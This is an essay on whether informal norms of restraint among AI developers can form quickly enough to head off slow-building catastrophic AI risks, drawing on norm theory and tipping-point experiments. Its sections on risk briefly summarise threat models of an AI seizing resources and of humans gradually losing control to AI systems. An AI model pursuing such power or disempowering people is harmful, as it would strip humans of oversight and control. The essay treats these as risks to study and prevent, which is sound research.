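# Whether social norms can form in time to govern slow-building catastrophic risks from AI

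## What a social norm is, and what it means for one to form in time

A social norm is an informal rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who does not. Norms cover small matters, such as tipping and returning favours, and larger ones, such as fair dealing between strangers. They may also play a part in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, the law covers only part of what they do, and some of the dangers researchers foresee would build up over years. The question is whether these companies, and the people around them, can settle on shared rules of restraint before such a danger becomes irreversible. This became a practical question in 2026, when leaders of rival developers said publicly that AI development should slow.

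The main difficulty is that people tend to agree on restraint after something has gone wrong. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that mature industries built up their safety norms over decades, often through accidents. A new technology has had no such period. Argument is a poor substitute for that experience. Sceptics reasonably want a detailed scenario before they take a catastrophic risk seriously, but people worried about the risk hesitate to write one, partly because it might help someone carry it out. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that anything short of an actual catastrophe would easily settle the disagreement.

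### When restraint counts as a norm

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model but has not yet tested it for dangerous capabilities. Releasing it today would win customers from rivals. The developer holds it back because it expects its rivals to hold back their untested models too.

Whether this is a social norm at work depends on the developer's reasons. The most exact account of those reasons comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her definition the developer must know that the rule exists and that it applies to cases like this one. It must also prefer to obey the rule, but only on condition that it holds two beliefs about other developers:

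- an *empirical expectation*: enough of them do in fact withhold untested models;
- a *normative expectation*: enough of them think that it ought to withhold its own, and may be ready to punish it if it does not.

A rule is a norm in a group when a large enough part of the group has this conditional preference. The group follows the norm when enough of those people believe the conditions hold. "Enough" has no fixed value, and each member may have a different threshold.

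A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it. Every developer might be willing to withhold a model if the others did, but release it anyway because it doubts that they will. From outside, that industry looks the same as one whose members would release regardless, but it is much closer to restraint because only beliefs would have to change. Withholding a model doesn't prove that a developer is following a norm either, since it may have found faults in the product. Bicchieri suggests testing whether someone is following a norm by asking what they would do if everyone else stopped complying. Someone who tells the truth only among truthful people is following a norm, and so is a developer that withholds a model but would release it as soon as its rivals released theirs.

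The developer needs a norm because its narrow interest points towards release. In the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri models this kind of conflict with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In her version each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Read "cooperate" as withholding and "defect" as releasing untested. Two self-interested companies both release, and each ends up with 1. A norm changes the way a company ranks the four outcomes:

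| What the developer and its rival do | Rank without the norm | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | Second | Best |
| Both release | Third | Second |
| Developer releases, rival withholds | Best | Third |
| Developer withholds, rival releases | Worst | Worst |

Between two norm followers, the game has two stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the developer, from best to worst, and *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will withhold. Withholding is then worth 3*p* and releasing is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the developer withholds when *p* is above one half. If being the only company to hold back is much worse, at −4 instead of 0, *p* has to exceed three quarters. The same norm therefore requires more trust when competition is fiercer. Trust is also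 easy to lose. Bicchieri notes that cooperation in repeated laboratory games of this sort starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

### Conventions, convictions and laws

A convention also rests on expectations, but people don't have to give up anything important to follow it. A trader on an exchange floor who invents her own hand signals loses the trade, so no one needs to punish her. Similarly, it would be a convention for AI developers to report their test results in one format so that customers could compare them, and a company that used its own format would mostly hurt itself. Bicchieri expects some conventions to become full norms, such as keeping to one side of the road. Drivers do this for their own safety, but a driver who doesn't endangers other people, who blame him for it.

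Whether AI developers need a norm or only a convention therefore depends on their incentives. If each would gain by releasing early while the others wait, they need a norm or a law. But each may be glad to wait as long as the others do, for example because one company's accident would damage the whole industry. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can share a stag if they all cooperate, or settle for a hare each if they don't trust one another. In that case, developers need only be confident that the others will wait, and a convention would be enough.

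A moral conviction does not depend on what others do. A developer whose founders thought it plainly wrong to release an untested model would hold it back even if every rival released one. Bicchieri concedes that convictions can give way under pressure, but a rival's breach is not by itself a reason to abandon one. Unlike a norm, a law is a written rule with formal penalties. People who break a norm face gossip, open criticism or exclusion, and sometimes nothing. For an AI company, these informal sanctions could include losing staff, customers or partners.

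Fear of sanctions makes people follow a norm only when others can see them break it, and rivals see little of what an AI developer does before release. According to Bicchieri, when violations are hard to see, a norm survives only if enough people follow it because they accept that others are right to expect it of them.

### Risks that build slowly

Most writing on AI catastrophe has concerned sudden events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a machine that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. She contrasts this view with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from many AI systems wear down a society's ability to recover, until an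 event it could otherwise have survived triggers a collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's account, society gradually becomes more fragile. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, forged media destroy shared standards of evidence, household devices are open to attack, governments watch their citizens, and automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, and countries that no longer trust each other or their own sources of information cannot organise a response. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which is minor.

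One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how fast a local shock can become a global one. But economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, which is the part of the hypothesis that most needs support.

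*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different build-up, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any triggering event or hostile machine. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the revenue, every state could move in that direction. Meanwhile the economy might grow quickly, and prosperity could hide the change.

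Neither account has a wrongdoer whom others could stop or a moment when everyone would see the danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or defining event. One untested release may do no identifiable harm, so the case for a developer to withhold it rests on what many such releases would do together.

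Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the reinterpretation, protest and organised resistance that major technologies have provoked in the past. A norm of restraint would be one form of that resistance. This is a good objection to scenarios in which society moves towards disaster without resisting, but it is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that noticing may not be enough, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and opinion. They list cultural norms in favour of human control among the possible remedies, but expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more people give up by keeping to a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it.

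### The timing condition

That leaves a question of time. Counting from the moment when a risk starts to build, a norm that arises in response to it can prevent lasting harm only if

*time to notice the risk + time for the norm to spread + time for it to become hard to break < time until the harm cannot be undone.*

Suppose it takes four years for people to see that untested releases are doing damage, three more for most developers to start withholding them, and another two before a company that breaks the norm reliably loses more than it gains. If the damage becomes permanent in year eight, the norm forms a year too late, even though nobody ignored the problem.

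Real cases are more complicated than this sum. The deadline can pass unnoticed. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the blackout is the visible disaster, but the world may have lost its capacity to recover some years earlier. The two sides are also not independent. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, weakens the means by which societies correct their mistakes, so the longer a response takes, the slower it may become. If AI also changes faster than norms can form, as some researchers who study norms suspect, the margin shrinks further. On the other hand, people sometimes agree on restraint before any harm occurs, which removes most of the waiting from the first term. A norm can also form in time but prescribe the wrong thing. For example, developers might all withhold their models until they had run certain tests, but those tests might miss the danger.

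### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. When a technology is new, society could easily change its course but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then businesses have invested and people have arranged their lives around the technology. The developer faces a small version of this dilemma. Before release, it can hold its model back at modest cost but can only guess at the consequences. After a year of use, it would know far more, but customers would depend on the product.

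Experience refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, in which control is impossible. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Control usually lags and then catches up, as when manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made cars cleaner. This counts as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime, which is another form of the timing condition. According to the article, the risks that societies have handled worst include those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and those from diffuse, loosely defined technologies. Slow-building risks from AI seem to fit all of these descriptions, so the record on car exhausts is only modestly reassuring.

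Collingridge responded to the difficulty of control by favouring decisions that people can later correct, an idea that writers on responsible innovation have taken up. Genus and Stirling complain that these writers undervalue his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open to avoid dependence on any one technology. Such remedies give a norm more time to form by delaying the point at which harm becomes permanent. Withholding an untested model is a correctable decision because the developer can still release it later, whereas releasing it for download is not, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

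### Who would hold the norm

A norm belongs to a particular group, and several groups matter here. AI companies are the most direct candidates, since they decide what to train and release. Because there are few of them, each can watch the others more easily, but a single defector is also a large share of the group. Bicchieri would expect a norm in a small group to need the conditional support of practically every member.

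The developers' staff are another group, whose norms might concern what work a decent engineer agrees to do. Employees see things that rivals and regulators cannot, and they can object or resign. Safety researchers at several leading developers have already left and said publicly that their employers were putting products first, as Barkett and colleagues record. The public can sanction a company by refusing to buy from it or work for it, or by voting for politicians who promise to restrain it. States can turn a norm into law, but they compete with one another as developers do, and a government may restrain its own developers only if it expects other governments to restrain theirs.

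The power of these groups may not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and boycotts to lose force as AI takes over work and people have less money of their own to spend. Engineers who threaten to resign would also lose their influence if companies no longer needed them.

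## How a norm starts and spreads

A government can impose a norm, a respected institution can recommend one, or a norm can grow out of many people's separate efforts to get along with each other. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, treats all three as possible sources of norms for AI. Laboratory games show how norms can form the third way, without a leader.

### Agreement without a leader

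In the naming game, two players look at a photograph of the same face, and each types a name for it without seeing what the other types. Both earn money if the names match and lose some if they don't. Each player then meets a new partner and tries again with the same photograph. The best guess is usually a name that recent partners have used, so successful names get repeated and unsuccessful ones disappear.

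Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran this game online with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people. A match earned each player 50 cents and a mismatch cost each 25 cents. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices. They didn't know how many others were playing, and they earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole group. There was no obvious name to choose, since the players in every game suggested more names than there were people.

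When any player could meet any other, every group still settled on a single name. In the groups of 24, one name had spread to over 60 per cent of players by round 12, and everyone was using it by round 22 at the latest. The group of 96 took about as long. Afterwards, every respondent from these groups could report the winning name, though none knew how many people were using it.

The outcome depended heavily on who met whom. In other games each player had only four possible partners, either neighbours on a ring or people picked at random. Some of the ring groups were matching half the time by round 4, faster than the groups in which everyone mixed. But then they stalled, and after 25 rounds the matching rate was still below 75 per cent and on average only a third of the players used the most popular name. Neighbours had settled on names that worked locally and had little reason to drop them.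 In the mixed groups, early failures kept these pockets from forming.

Any name would have worked as well as the one that won. The game therefore explains how people come to agree, but gives no reason to expect them to agree on something sensible.

### How a minority overturns a convention

AI developers already have habits about when to test and release models, and a norm of restraint would have to displace some of those habits. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how groups replace an established convention, which is harder than forming one from nothing. They divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group settle on a name. Confederates working for the researchers then began to use a different name and never gave way.

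In five groups the confederates made up less than a quarter of the players. All five attempts failed, including one with 21 per cent, and by the end an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

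The change is this abrupt because each switch makes the next one more likely. Centola and colleagues model an ordinary player as someone who remembers the names that recent partners used and picks the most common one. With a memory of about twelve encounters, the model correctly predicts 80 per cent of the choices people made. If a fifth of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, the chance that a given player has met the new name in at least seven of the last twelve encounters is about 0.4 per cent. If a quarter of the group is committed, the chance is about 1.4 per cent. Both chances are small, but each player who switches then exposes others to the new name. Players who switch also keep meeting the old name, and they go back to it unless enough others join them first, which happens only when the committed group is above the critical mass.

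Centola and colleagues warn against treating the 25 per cent figure as universal. In the simulations in their *Supplementary Materials* (2018), the critical mass rises to about 40 per cent if people remember their last hundred encounters. It falls below 10 per cent if people like the new name twice as much as the old one. Ten groups of strangers playing for ten cents a round are also a narrow base for claims about society. Still, the experiment shows that a minority with no special authority can overturn a settled convention, provided its members don't give up.

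### Thresholds

The ordinary players in this model all decide in the same way, but real people differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out the consequences of these differences. He defines a person's threshold as the share of the group that must act before that person will too, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

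His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The crowds are otherwise identical, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

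Granovetter generalises this with a simple rule. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second crowd it stops at 1 per cent, because only 1 per cent of people have a threshold of 1 per cent or lower.

The jump also occurs when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter considers a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds cluster closely around that average, no more than about six people riot. Once their standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, nearly everyone does. A more divided crowd can therefore produce a much larger riot than a uniform one with the same average threshold, because it contains more people who are willing to act early.

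Inferring what people want from what they do is therefore risky. A reporter would call the first crowd radical and the second law-abiding. Likewise, a norm of restraint that only one developer follows might spread if just one other developer had a lower threshold for adopting it.

Real cascades may be somewhat sturdier than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in Granovetter's model makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the group. If someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally acts after seeing only one other person do so, the cascade can continue even when nobody has a threshold of 1.

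### Why change takes people by surprise

Thresholds are hard to observe, partly because people hide what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this fact. In it, each citizen has a private preference between the government and the opposition, and a public preference that may differ from it. Citizens choose their public preference by weighing the rewards and punishments it would bring against the discomfort of hiding what they really prefer. They don't consider the effect on the country, since one person's voice makes almost no difference.

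While the opposition looks weak, most people who dislike the government keep quiet, which makes the opposition look even weaker. A minor event can persuade a few of them to speak out. That makes speaking out a little safer for the next few, who dislike the government slightly less. People who sincerely prefer the government hold out longest, but support that seemed solid can collapse within months.

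Kuran's best example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure, and sixteen months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive it. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would admit him when his French visa ran out. Lenin similarly predicted in a speech in Switzerland in early 1917 that his own generation would die before the revolution came. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran extended the account to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their hostility to communist governments misled even themselves about how likely an uprising was.

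After a revolution, people air grievances they used to hide, which explains why the change looks inevitable in hindsight even though it was hard to foresee. Because people hide their grievances beforehand, the theory is also hard to use for prediction, since a quiet country may be either content or frightened.

Private support for restraint is also hard to judge at AI companies. An engineer who thinks her employer is moving too fast may keep quiet to protect her career. If many engineers do this, support for restraint is greater than it looks. But where caution is good for a company's reputation, executives may praise it in public while privately preferring to race, which would make a norm look closer than it is.

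### How groups stay stuck

Concealment can't fully explain bad norms, because groups sometimes keep one even when everyone knows they would all be better off without it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) created this situation in a laboratory for *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, with 1,020 students in 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, each player met a random partner, and each chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for a player when more people in the society chose the other colour. The first people to switch to green therefore paid the largest penalties.

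To see whether the players would abandon blue, the researchers then changed the rewards, one player at a time, until everyone earned more from green. All the players knew that this was happening and how fast.

The answer should depend on how the gain from green compares with the cost of being out of step. Call the gain *b*, the maximum penalty *p*, and the share of other players who have already moved *q*. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of people on the other side. Someone who picks green can then expect to lose *p*(1 − *q*)², and someone who picks blue can expect to lose *pq*². Green becomes the better choice when *b* is greater than the difference, *p*(1 − 2*q*), or in other words when

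*q* > ½ − *b*/2*p*.

Andreoni and colleagues define a tipping threshold, the share of a group that must switch to a new norm before switching stops bringing a loss. Anyone who switches earlier needs a reason to accept that loss. In their model, the reason is a belief that one's own example will bring the change forward. With a threshold of 43 per cent, their formula implies that a player will go first only if she expects to hasten the change by about six rounds. With a threshold of 30 per cent, one and a half rounds is enough. They estimated from the results that the average player expected to hasten the change by about 1.7 rounds.

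They ran six societies under each of nine conditions:

| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Societies that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
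| Bonus for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people now prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

With only six societies in each row, the difference between three and four means little, but the larger differences are more informative. Players who could choose the penalty raised it over time, especially after losing money to a mismatch, even though a lower penalty would have made change cheaper. Sanctions protect whatever norm is already in place, and people who have just lost money because someone else didn't conform tend to make the sanctions harsher.

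Faster news didn't help, apparently because it quickly showed early movers that they were alone. The poll did help, although it didn't change anyone's rewards. Players learned from it that others wanted to move too, which Kuran's citizens don't find out until the change is nearly over.

Most of the people who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to dislike conforming and to be more willing to take risks. So a group may need members who will accept a loss to start a change, and it may not have any.

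### From advocates to habit

Laboratory societies last about an hour. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reviews research on how norms spread among states, with examples such as votes for women and the laws of war. It divides the life of a successful norm into three stages.

*Emergence.* Advocates, known as norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a first group of states. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could follow the rule and still win. Advocates also need an organisation to work through, and Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross. Sometimes advocates break existing norms on purpose, as the suffragettes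 did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

A norm cascades once enough states have adopted it, and others then follow with much less persuasion. They follow because they face pressure to conform, want other states to see them as legitimate, and have leaders who want to think well of themselves. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after that countries did so without any domestic pressure.

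*Internalisation.* Eventually people stop arguing about the norm and take it for granted. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink report that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about a third of states have adopted it. In May 1997 some 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. By December, 124 had accepted the treaty. Writing the rule down usually helps a norm spread, because a text makes clear what counts as a breach and who should respond. Votes for women, however, spread without any such international rule.

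Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines added little by renouncing them. Britain and France both produced mines, so they may have helped set off the cascade when they changed position in mid-1997. Moral standing can make a state critical too, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

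The figure of a third of states deserves less confidence than the stages do, because it comes from norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point and that nobody has a good theory of when one will occur. The figure also does not confirm the 25 per cent from the naming game, though the two are similar in size. Finnemore and Sikkink count states that have adopted a norm for whatever reason, some of which might abandon it, while Centola and colleagues counted people who would never change their minds.

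### Whether this carries over to AI developers

About six companies lead the development of the most capable models, so one committed company is 17 per cent of the group and two are 33 per cent. Taken at face value, the naming experiments suggest that two committed companies could get the rest to adopt their norm.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The groups in those experiments had at least 20 members, and Centola and Baronchelli caution that small groups can behave very differently from large ones. Bicchieri also expects a norm in a small group to need nearly everyone. Six members are too few to make gaps in the thresholds unlikely, and a single gap can stop the norm from spreading. Suppose two developers will withhold untested models whatever happens, three will do so once three others do, and the last will do so once four others do. Only the first two will ever withhold. If just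 one of the middle three needed only two others, all six would end up withholding.

The companies are also unequal. Centola and colleagues assume that everyone has the same power, but the other models can drop that assumption. Granovetter lets friends count for twice as much as strangers, and Kuran weights each citizen by influence. If the leading developer counted for four times as much as each of the other five, it would have 44 per cent of the total weight, and any two of the others would together have 22 per cent. Which companies moved first could then matter more than how many did.

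The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. It was still worth having, because each country that stops laying mines saves lives whatever the others do. But if a single untested AI model could cause a catastrophe, every developer capable of building one would be critical by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, and compliance by five out of six would not be enough. Slow-building risks may be easier to handle than sudden ones, because if the harm accumulates over many releases, partial compliance at least slows it.

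The most serious difficulty is incentives. In the naming game, nobody gains by using a different name once everyone else agrees. But a safety rule that costs money can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which agreement among a developer's rivals does not remove the temptation to cheat and may increase it. In such a game, a company that cares only about its narrow interest will not comply however many of its rivals do, so a cascade of adoption stops when it reaches that company.

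Cascades become possible again among developers that would rather comply if the others do, the preference that Bicchieri's definition requires. In the earlier example, such a developer withheld its model only if it thought its rival's chance of withholding was above one half, or above three quarters when being the only one to hold back was very damaging. If it applies the same thresholds to the share of its five rivals that are withholding, it needs three of them to withhold in the first case and four in the second. Two committed companies would not be enough to start a cascade in either case, unless their example persuaded others to expect more compliance than they could yet see.

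The committed companies would also have to stay in business until the norm spread. A developer that holds back alone can lose customers every month, whereas confederates in an experiment lose nothing by holding out. The players who led the change to green are a closer comparison, and most of them ended up poorer as a result.

A poll worked well in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, where players had no reason to mislead each other. Anyone who preferred green gained when others moved to green, and so wanted them to know that preference. A developer in a stag hunt is in the same position, since it wants to wait provided its rivals do too. For developers like this, a poll in which they honestly shared their intentions could be enough. But a developer that hopes to release while others wait would also say that it favoured waiting. Rivals can't tell the two kinds apart from what they say,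 so when developers can gain by cheating, it takes more than shared expectations to keep a norm in place.

The experiments may apply better to the developers' staff. A company has many researchers who work together every day, and much of what they expect of each other, such as how to document a test or when to raise a concern, is close to pure coordination. A minority of them could plausibly change such a practice without anyone's permission. They could not delay a profitable release in the same way, because their employer bears the cost and makes the decision.

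## How long norms take, and how fast AI moves

Whether a norm can form in time depends partly on how long norms take, which varies enormously. Players in the naming game agreed on a name within an hour, whereas foot-binding lasted about a thousand years in China and then largely disappeared within a generation. Economists have built models that explain some of this variation and give a rough idea of what would make a norm among AI developers form quickly or slowly.

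### Why established conventions last

In these models, people usually do whatever is best for them given what others have been doing, but occasionally do something else, by mistake or as an experiment. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) describes a game that many different people play in turn, each with only partial information about earlier rounds. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) describes a group in which successful choices spread and random changes, or mutations, can occur in every period. In both, a convention survives isolated deviations because anyone who deviates alone does worse and goes back. It changes only when enough people happen to deviate together that the rest do better by joining them.

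Such coincidences can take a very long time to occur. Suppose each of 20 players deviates with probability 0.05 in each round, independently of the others, and the group switches to a new convention if at least 8 deviate at once. The chance of a switch in any given round is

*P* = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 8 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* players out of 20. This comes to about 0.0000029, and the expected wait is 1/*P*, or about 350,000 rounds. A group of 6 that needs only 3 deviators can expect to wait about 450 rounds. Both figures depend heavily on how often people deviate:

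| Chance that a player deviates in a round | Expected wait if 3 of 6 must deviate | Expected wait if 8 of 20 must deviate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51,000 rounds | 88 billion rounds |
| 0.05 | 450 rounds | 350,000 rounds |
| 0.20 | 10 rounds | 31 rounds |

The smaller group could be the six leading AI developers. If three of them happened to withhold their untested models in the same round, and continued until the others responded, each of the others would see three of its five rivals withholding. That is enough for the developer in the earlier example, which complies when its rivals are more likely than not to comply. If developers reconsidered their practice once a month, the 450 rounds would take about 37 years. Where holding back alone is more damaging, each developer needs to see four rivals withholding, and the wait rises to about 11,600 rounds, or more than 900 years.

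The economists were more interested in which convention people would follow most of the time in the very long run than in how long they would take to reach it. When there are two conventions to choose from, it is usually the "risk-dominant" one, which is the better choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to follow either. It may not be the convention everyone would prefer.

Suppose two developers face a stag hunt in which each earns 4 if both wait, a developer that releases earns 3 whatever its rival does, and one that waits alone earns nothing. Both do best if they wait together, but a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to wait or release expects 2 from waiting and 3 from releasing, so releasing is risk-dominant. In a group of 20 with these payoffs, a player who is releasing will switch to waiting only if at least 15 of the others wait, while a player who is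 waiting will switch to releasing if just 5 of the others release. With a deviation rate of 0.05, a norm of waiting would last about 390 rounds on average before enough players deviated at once to break it. A norm of releasing would last more than two quadrillion rounds. A run of mistakes could therefore destroy a norm of restraint even when restraint is best for everyone.

### What shortens the wait

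These very long waits depend on several assumptions, including that everyone responds to everyone else. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that in a large group where anyone may meet anyone, what people do depends mainly on what they did in the past, because random switches are too rare to make a difference over any realistic period. If people deal only with a few neighbours, a better convention can take over much sooner.

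If the same 20 players are arranged on a ring, each responds only to the person on either side. If the new practice is also slightly better than the old one, two neighbours who deviate together support each other, and each gives the next person along a reason to join. At a deviation rate of 0.05, the first such pair appears after about 21 rounds on average in the ring of 20 and after fewer than three in a ring of 200, because a longer ring has more places for a pair to appear. In the naming experiment, by contrast, the groups on a ring got stuck because no name was better than any other, so nothing drove a pocket of agreement to grow.

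The six companies all watch one another, so they are not much like a ring. Their staff are closer to a ring, because an engineer responds mostly to her own team, and a team that adopts a good practice can keep it while the rest of the company catches up.

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, looked for conditions under which a practice spreads quickly whatever the size or shape of the network. People in their model don't always pick the best option, but they are more likely to pick an option the better it pays. Let *x* be the share of a person's contacts who have adopted the new practice, and *α* its advantage over the old one, so that *α* = 1 means twice as good. The new practice then pays more than the old by

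*D* = (1 + *α*)*x* − (1 − *x*),

and the person adopts it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵝᴰ), where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. If *β* is 2.94, 5 per cent of people try the practice before anyone else has adopted it.

Suppose a fifth of the group has adopted the new practice. If it is 25 per cent better than the old one, a person who reconsiders will choose it with a probability of about 17 per cent. That is less than a fifth, so adoption tends to fall back. If it is 150 per cent better, the probability is about 29 per cent and adoption keeps rising. With a large enough advantage, adoption keeps rising from every level up to a half, and the group no longer has to wait for many people to deviate at once.

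Kreindler and Young prove that an advantage of more than 83 per cent is enough for a practice to spread quickly if at least 5 per cent of people try it unprompted. With an advantage of 150 per cent, a majority will adopt it before people have reconsidered an average of 80 times each, in any network. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extended this kind of guarantee to networks in which influence runs only one way. Practices also spread more easily if people look at very few others. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) restates an earlier result by Kreindler and Young on this. The result implies that if people look at samples of three and the practice is more than twice as good as the existing one, it spreads quickly however rarely they make mistakes, because one adopter in the sample is enough to make switching worthwhile.

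Colleagues who review a working practice every week would take about 18 months to reconsider it 80 times. Companies that revisit their release policy every three months would take 20 years, even under these favourable conditions.

The conditions are also hard to meet. In the stag hunt above, waiting has an advantage of about −67 per cent on Kreindler and Young's measure, because it counts what a developer loses by waiting alone. For the advantage to reach 83 per cent, waiting together would have to be worth about 8.5 to each developer instead of 4. No such figure exists in a prisoner's dilemma, and a switch to restraint there would not last, however it came about.

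These waits all assume that people deviate independently, which is unrealistic when something happens that everyone notices. Suppose that once in a hundred rounds, on average, an event gives every player a 50% chance of deviating. The expected wait in the group of 20 then falls from 350,000 rounds to about 115. The expected wait in the group of 6 is almost exactly the same, because nearly all of the time is spent waiting for the event.

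The models also leave out people who try to change a convention. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, considers this reasonable for large groups, where one person rarely makes a difference, but accepts that a prominent member of a village or small professional body can sometimes establish a new norm fairly quickly. However, prominent people also have the most to lose if they fail. Duelling lasted as long as it did partly because the upper classes, whose example could have ended it, were the ones who practised it. Similarly, a leading AI developer's example would have the most influence, but the developer could lose its lead by setting one.

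### How long real changes have taken

Young finds that real-world norms tend to stay the same for long periods and then change in a burst. They can outlast the reasons for them by decades. In the early 1960s the United States changed its pension law so that people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with essentially the same expected benefits. The change was public, but many people ignored it, and 65 remained a clear peak in the retirement figures until well into the 1990s.

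Small groups can be much quicker when they have no existing norm to displace. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which groups of six people bargained repeatedly with a computer over 17 units. Each side demanded a share, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 17. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six people came to demand the same amount, after 33 rounds on average. But the amount ranged from 9 to 14, so groups in much the same position ended up with quite different norms.

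Foot-binding is the best-known case of a harmful convention that collapsed. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that it survived because parents wanted their daughters to marry well. Some parents who thought the practice useless followed it anyway, since a family that stopped alone would damage its daughter's prospects without changing what anyone else expected of a bride. China's Manchu rulers failed to abolish it in 1665, despite intimidating penalties, and an edict of 1847 also failed. Influential writers condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, apparently to no effect.

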